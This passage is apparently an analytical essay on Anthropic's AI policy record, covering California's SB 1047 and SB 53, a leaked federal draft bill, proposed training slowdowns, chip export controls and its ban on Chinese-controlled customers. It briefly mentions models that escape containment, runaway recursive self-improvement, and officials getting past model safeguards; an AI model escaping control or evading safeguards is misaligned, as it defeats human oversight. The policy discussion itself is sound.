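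Amodei gave his own account in a post on X in December 2026, replying to an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) has a full Chinese translation. Amodei wrote that all the large AI companies hated SB 1047, and that it had almost no chance of becoming law unless at least one of them became neutral. He said he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor. He also said one investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

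This is Amodei's version of events. But the large companies fought SB 1047, which would be strange if the bill would have protected them from small ones. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, asked for a weaker bill, which a company seeking heavy burdens for its rivals would not do.

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. The company's revenue in the previous year had been below the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties, but it was growing so fast that it would soon have to meet them. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, which the bill's sponsors weakened so that another large company would stay neutral.

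In June 2026 Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by outside evaluators, with government power to stop a release. The table compares this proposal with the two California bills.

| Measure | Who must comply | Size threshold | Open-weight models | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
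| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of the largest models | More than 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training costs | Covered, but the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control | Sought changes, then gave cautious support |
| SB 53 (2025, in force) | Frontier developers | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Covered, with no duty to recall copies | Endorsed it |
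| Anthropic's federal framework (June 2026) | Developers of models above a set amount of computing power | Training compute | No separate rule in Amodei's outline | Wrote it |

Neither California bill supports LeCun's fear that safety laws will outlaw open-weight models, though SB 1047 could have made their developers more cautious. The June proposal gives him more reason to worry. Amodei wants unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but nobody can recall downloaded copies. He also wants developers to protect their model weights, the trained parameters, from theft. That duty would make no sense for a developer that publishes its weights if it applied strictly to every model above the threshold. Explicitly exempting such developers from it would remove part of the problem, but a regulator would still have reason to be stricter with a release that can't be undone.

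The states went further in 2026. Amodei credits Anthropic with a key role in passing the strongest AI safety law in the country, Illinois's SB 315. In Massachusetts, a Senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. Repeated evaluations would cost Anthropic money and take up management time, while start-ups would not have to undergo them, which is close to the opposite of what LeCun and Huang accuse Anthropic of wanting.

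### The leaked federal draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time the complaints came from people who want strict regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

One objection was that the outside evaluators who would assess each developer's models could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for the evaluators later.

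Blocking a dangerous model would also be difficult. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that nothing in the text required the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

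The third objection was to preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including the Illinois law that Amodei is proud of. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then have strengthened the rules. Hashim thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, though better on security and on models that escape containment.

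Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put Anthropic's published framework into legal language at policymakers' request, and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption section, and compared the blocking procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that in a workplace emergency a court can issue a temporary order before the company has had a chance to respond. He wants AI emergencies handled the same way, with the danger stopped first and the arguments heard afterward.

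Cimino also defended the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which came from California's SB 53. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that, although Amodei treats the breach as one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft. He conceded that its preemption section was too broad and that the draft looked too much like a finished bill. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. But he defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency becomes more rigorous when it must justify itself to a judge, whereas one that can block any model at will doesn't need a careful procedure and may grow lax.

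That is a reasonable case for letting judges review a blocking order, but it doesn't explain why they should be told to weigh only the harm of blocking, or why review could not follow an emergency order. Amodei also wrote that what Anthropic advocates in private matches what it publishes, but the two differed on evaluators. His June essay proposed a government agency, or private bodies authorised and inspected by the government, as evaluators, while the leaked draft let evaluators certify themselves.

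The draft is the strongest evidence that Anthropic has used its influence to protect itself. Weak audits, a reluctant court and no stricter state laws would have suited every frontier developer. But LeCun and Huang accuse Anthropic of trying to keep competitors out, which lenient rules would not do. Hashim suspects that Anthropic wanted protection from an administration that had already targeted it. The company might sincerely fear an unchecked power to block models, particularly after the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

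### Slowing down

While the draft was circulating, Amodei was asking for stronger measures. In his September essay, he proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating limits on AI progress among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The wait is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

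He also changed Anthropic's position on preemption. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking a comfortable law for itself would have wanted the federal law to be a ceiling and compliance to protect it from such liability.

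David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had been making similar accusations since September, when he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and suggested that a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

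Sacks and the safety advocates were attacking different documents. The October draft gave the government little power over Anthropic, while the November plan would give the government a great deal, including the power to block training. Someone who distrusts large companies can object to the first for regulating them too lightly and to the second for giving them a regulator they could win over.

The suspicion is also more plausible than it was in 2024, when the large companies opposed SB 1047. By December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were calling for limits too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting him set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow down.

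Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers depends on who has to wait. If every developer must wait 90 days, the ranking stays roughly as it is. A wait triggered only by models that advance the frontier would be a poor way to keep out competitors, because the leader would have to pause while others caught up, and start-ups training smaller models would be unaffected. Mandatory audits and a government veto over training could still favour companies with large legal departments, so Sacks's charge would be stronger if those requirements applied to more than the few largest developers.

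*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic has since slowed down. Amodei disclosed in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

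Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on the next one, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Fear of falling behind competitors would explain the difference.

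## The dispute over China: chips and Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic and Nvidia were arguing about China before Huang and Amodei fell out over jobs. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on advanced AI chips and model weights and was due to take effect on May 15. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most other countries could buy chips within limits.

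Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to keep and tighten the rule. The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Chips have doubled in performance about every two years, so a country that can buy only older ones falls further behind each year. Anthropic estimated that by 2027 training could cost such a country ten times as much. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. If both trends held, the American lead in computing power would grow by two-thirds every year and more than quadruple in three years.

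Anthropic's main example was DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had startled Silicon Valley that January. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the chip embargo was the company's main constraint and that Chinese labs might need up to four times the computing power for the same results. But DeepSeek bought its first 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls covered them. Its success shows how much Chinese labs depend on American chips and how close a good lab can come to the frontier despite the controls.

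Anthropic wanted to narrow one loophole that let a buyer in the middle tier purchase the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Ten shell companies, each buying just under the limit, could collect almost 17,000.

### Lobsters and a false belly

*Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about its submission, described Chinese smuggling cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. It said smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics processors alongside live lobsters. According to Nolan's *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (2025), Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was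 bigger than any one company's interest.

Both incidents happened. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*, customs officers caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors hidden under a fake pregnancy belly. In 2023 Hong Kong officers arrested two people with 70 high-end "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters.

Neither case is good evidence about AI chips. The Intel processors were CPUs, the general-purpose chips found in any computer, and "computer display cards" could mean graphics cards for gaming. Anthropic's wording was literally accurate, but in an argument about AI chips it implied more than the cases show. Nvidia was wrong to call documented seizures tall tales, and it did not answer Anthropic's more serious claim about shell companies in third countries.

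### Huawei's factories and Amodei's calendar

Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that US chipmakers were "being pushed out of China", which he called the world's largest market, and that the Diffusion Rule would force a similar retreat from the rest of the world. "Our absence will not stop demand", he said, adding that Huawei was already stepping in to replace Nvidia.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, later asked the administration to keep some of the rule's provisions in a replacement, including those that encourage companies to train frontier models in the United States.

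Huang is right that controls cost Nvidia sales. Whether they also strengthen Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. Anthropic told the Commerce Department that only about 20% of one of Huawei's leading chips came off the production line without defects, and that a newer model delivered half the computing power per watt of Nvidia's best. If Huawei can already sell every usable chip it makes, new customers will not quickly increase its output. Over ten years, though, revenue from a protected home market would pay for many new factories.

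The two companies therefore disagree partly about timing. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by about 2027 and thought the first nation to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who believes that will accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a lead now. Huang considers such predictions overblown, so he sees little benefit in giving up the Chinese market.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the Trump administration's move to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He also said that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported, so in his view the sales would give China chips it could not soon make itself.

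Amodei's comparison of H200 sales to nuclear weapons sales is poor, because an H200 can run software for a hospital as well as for an army, while a nuclear weapon has no civilian use. But he made it two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and few chief executives would talk this way about a major investor's sales just to win attention.

Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with a policy paper that uses the phrase "export controls" 16 times, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. Anthropic argued that tighter controls and other measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, said such statements were "essentially aimed at safeguarding its own commercial interests".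 Nvidia had made almost the same accusation a year earlier.

### What Huang conceded

On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He and Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also stressed that the supply chain was complicated because Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers who build them into computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

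Huang acknowledged that chips are smuggled to China but insisted that Nvidia had obeyed every export law and had never knowingly diverted chips, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. That admission does not commit him to any view of how much smuggling happens, and it does not show that the lobster case involved AI chips.

Nvidia had reason to take chip smuggling more seriously than it did. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. He already knew of the investigation when Nvidia's spokesperson ridiculed Anthropic's smuggling claims in 2025. About a month later, in June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list. The investigation does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang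 told House members that as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

Smuggling also weakens part of Huang's case against controls, because Chinese buyers would hardly take the risk if Huawei's chips were nearly as good. It is a problem for Anthropic's position too, since the controls achieve less as more chips get through. TechSpot noted a report that a server with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Buyers can also use chips in other countries without importing them, which customs checks can't prevent. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

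### More than half Chinese-owned

Anthropic can choose its own customers, though it can't control who buys Nvidia's chips. It already barred users in China, but Chinese companies had been getting around the ban through subsidiaries abroad. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

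Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. The Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so the firm falls under the ban on Chinese control, even though multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company only 48% of it. If the holding company owned 30% of the firm and the German founders owned the rest, the firm could normally keep using Claude.

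Anthropic's reasons were mostly about security. Authorities in China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such companies might use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military. They might also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

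Anthropic is one of those companies, so its competitive interest in the rule is documented. The rule also cost Anthropic revenue, which an executive put in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that means $200 million a year, the loss was about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it opposed turning trade and technology into political weapons, according to CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, expected Anthropic's ban to have a modest commercial effect because many Chinese groups were already choosing local AI. Liang and Hu (2025), in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, similarly argued that the ban would not hold China back. If they are right, the ban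 gives Anthropic little protection from Chinese rivals.

One objection came from an Anthropic researcher, Yao Shunyu, after the company's announcement called China an adversarial nation. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent.) He left for Google DeepMind that autumn and wrote on his personal website that Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements accounted for about 40% of his decision, though other reasons mattered more. He thought most of his colleagues also disagreed with such statements, but his resignation alone can't show what they believed.

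### VPNs, passports and fake accounts

Some of the companies the rule was meant to exclude kept using Claude. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other firms went through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's cloud, and the financial technology company Ant also found workarounds. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) summarised these findings from the *Financial Times* in July 2026. Anthropic already blocked payments from Chinese banks, and it responded by stepping up detection, as Chang (2026) noted in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*.

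Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April, and in November it updated its policy to make location and ownership explicit conditions of access. Some users lost their accounts after a review had accepted their Chinese passports, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A passport is poor evidence of eligibility, since a Chinese citizen working for a British company in London is eligible while a British citizen working for ByteDance there is not.

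Distillation is harder to police. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it on an industrial scale. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that many people in China saw this as hypocritical. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of training Claude on pirated books lends some support to that complaint.

In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 1,160 per account, few enough for one account to pass as a busy programmer's. Alibaba had not responded by the end of August, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

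OpenAI and Google have also expressed concern about the use of their models in China, Bloomberg reported. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but that does not require fake accounts. It is less clear how much Chinese labs gain from distilling Claude, since the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved.

### The government's own block

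The US government, not Anthropic, imposed the broadest restriction on access to Claude. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) traced the order to the Commerce Department, whose officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

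Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone and called the order disproportionate. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Although LeCun is a critic of Anthropic, he condemned the block as medieval (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

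The order treated customers in France and China alike, whereas Anthropic's rule would affect a French customer only if a Chinese company controlled it. But the order put Anthropic in a position similar to Nvidia's. Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting foreigners off drew their attention to China's open models. Huang makes a similar argument about chips and Huawei.

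### What the policies cost Anthropic

The ownership rule probably hurts Anthropic's business more than it protects it. In July 2026 the company described itself as the only frontier developer that refuses to serve Chinese-controlled firms based outside China. Those firms can therefore buy from its American competitors, and a lab that wants to distil a strong model can try OpenAI's or Google's. Anthropic alone loses the sales, but it shares any benefit from slowing Chinese developers with those competitors.

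The cost has probably grown as well. If Chinese-controlled companies would still account for 4% of revenue without the rule, it now costs Anthropic more than $3 billion a year at its October 2026 run-rate. That is an upper-end guess, since some of these companies would have chosen Chinese models and others are paying for Claude through workarounds.

Export controls are much more favorable to Anthropic's business. Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses no revenue when Nvidia can't ship them to China. Its Chinese rivals have less computing power to train with, and chips that Nvidia can't sell there may become available to American buyers, including Anthropic. The main drawback is Nvidia's anger, which could hurt Anthropic because it needs so many Nvidia chips. Nvidia has still invested in the company.

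Anthropic was still tightening its ownership rule a year after announcing it, closing the accounts of paying customers whom its American rivals would be glad to serve. It would have had little reason to do so if it had adopted the rule to look principled while asking for strong export controls. A cynic could suspect that motive because Anthropic used the rule's announcement to call again for those controls, and giving up a few hundred million dollars might have been a cheap way to look principled.
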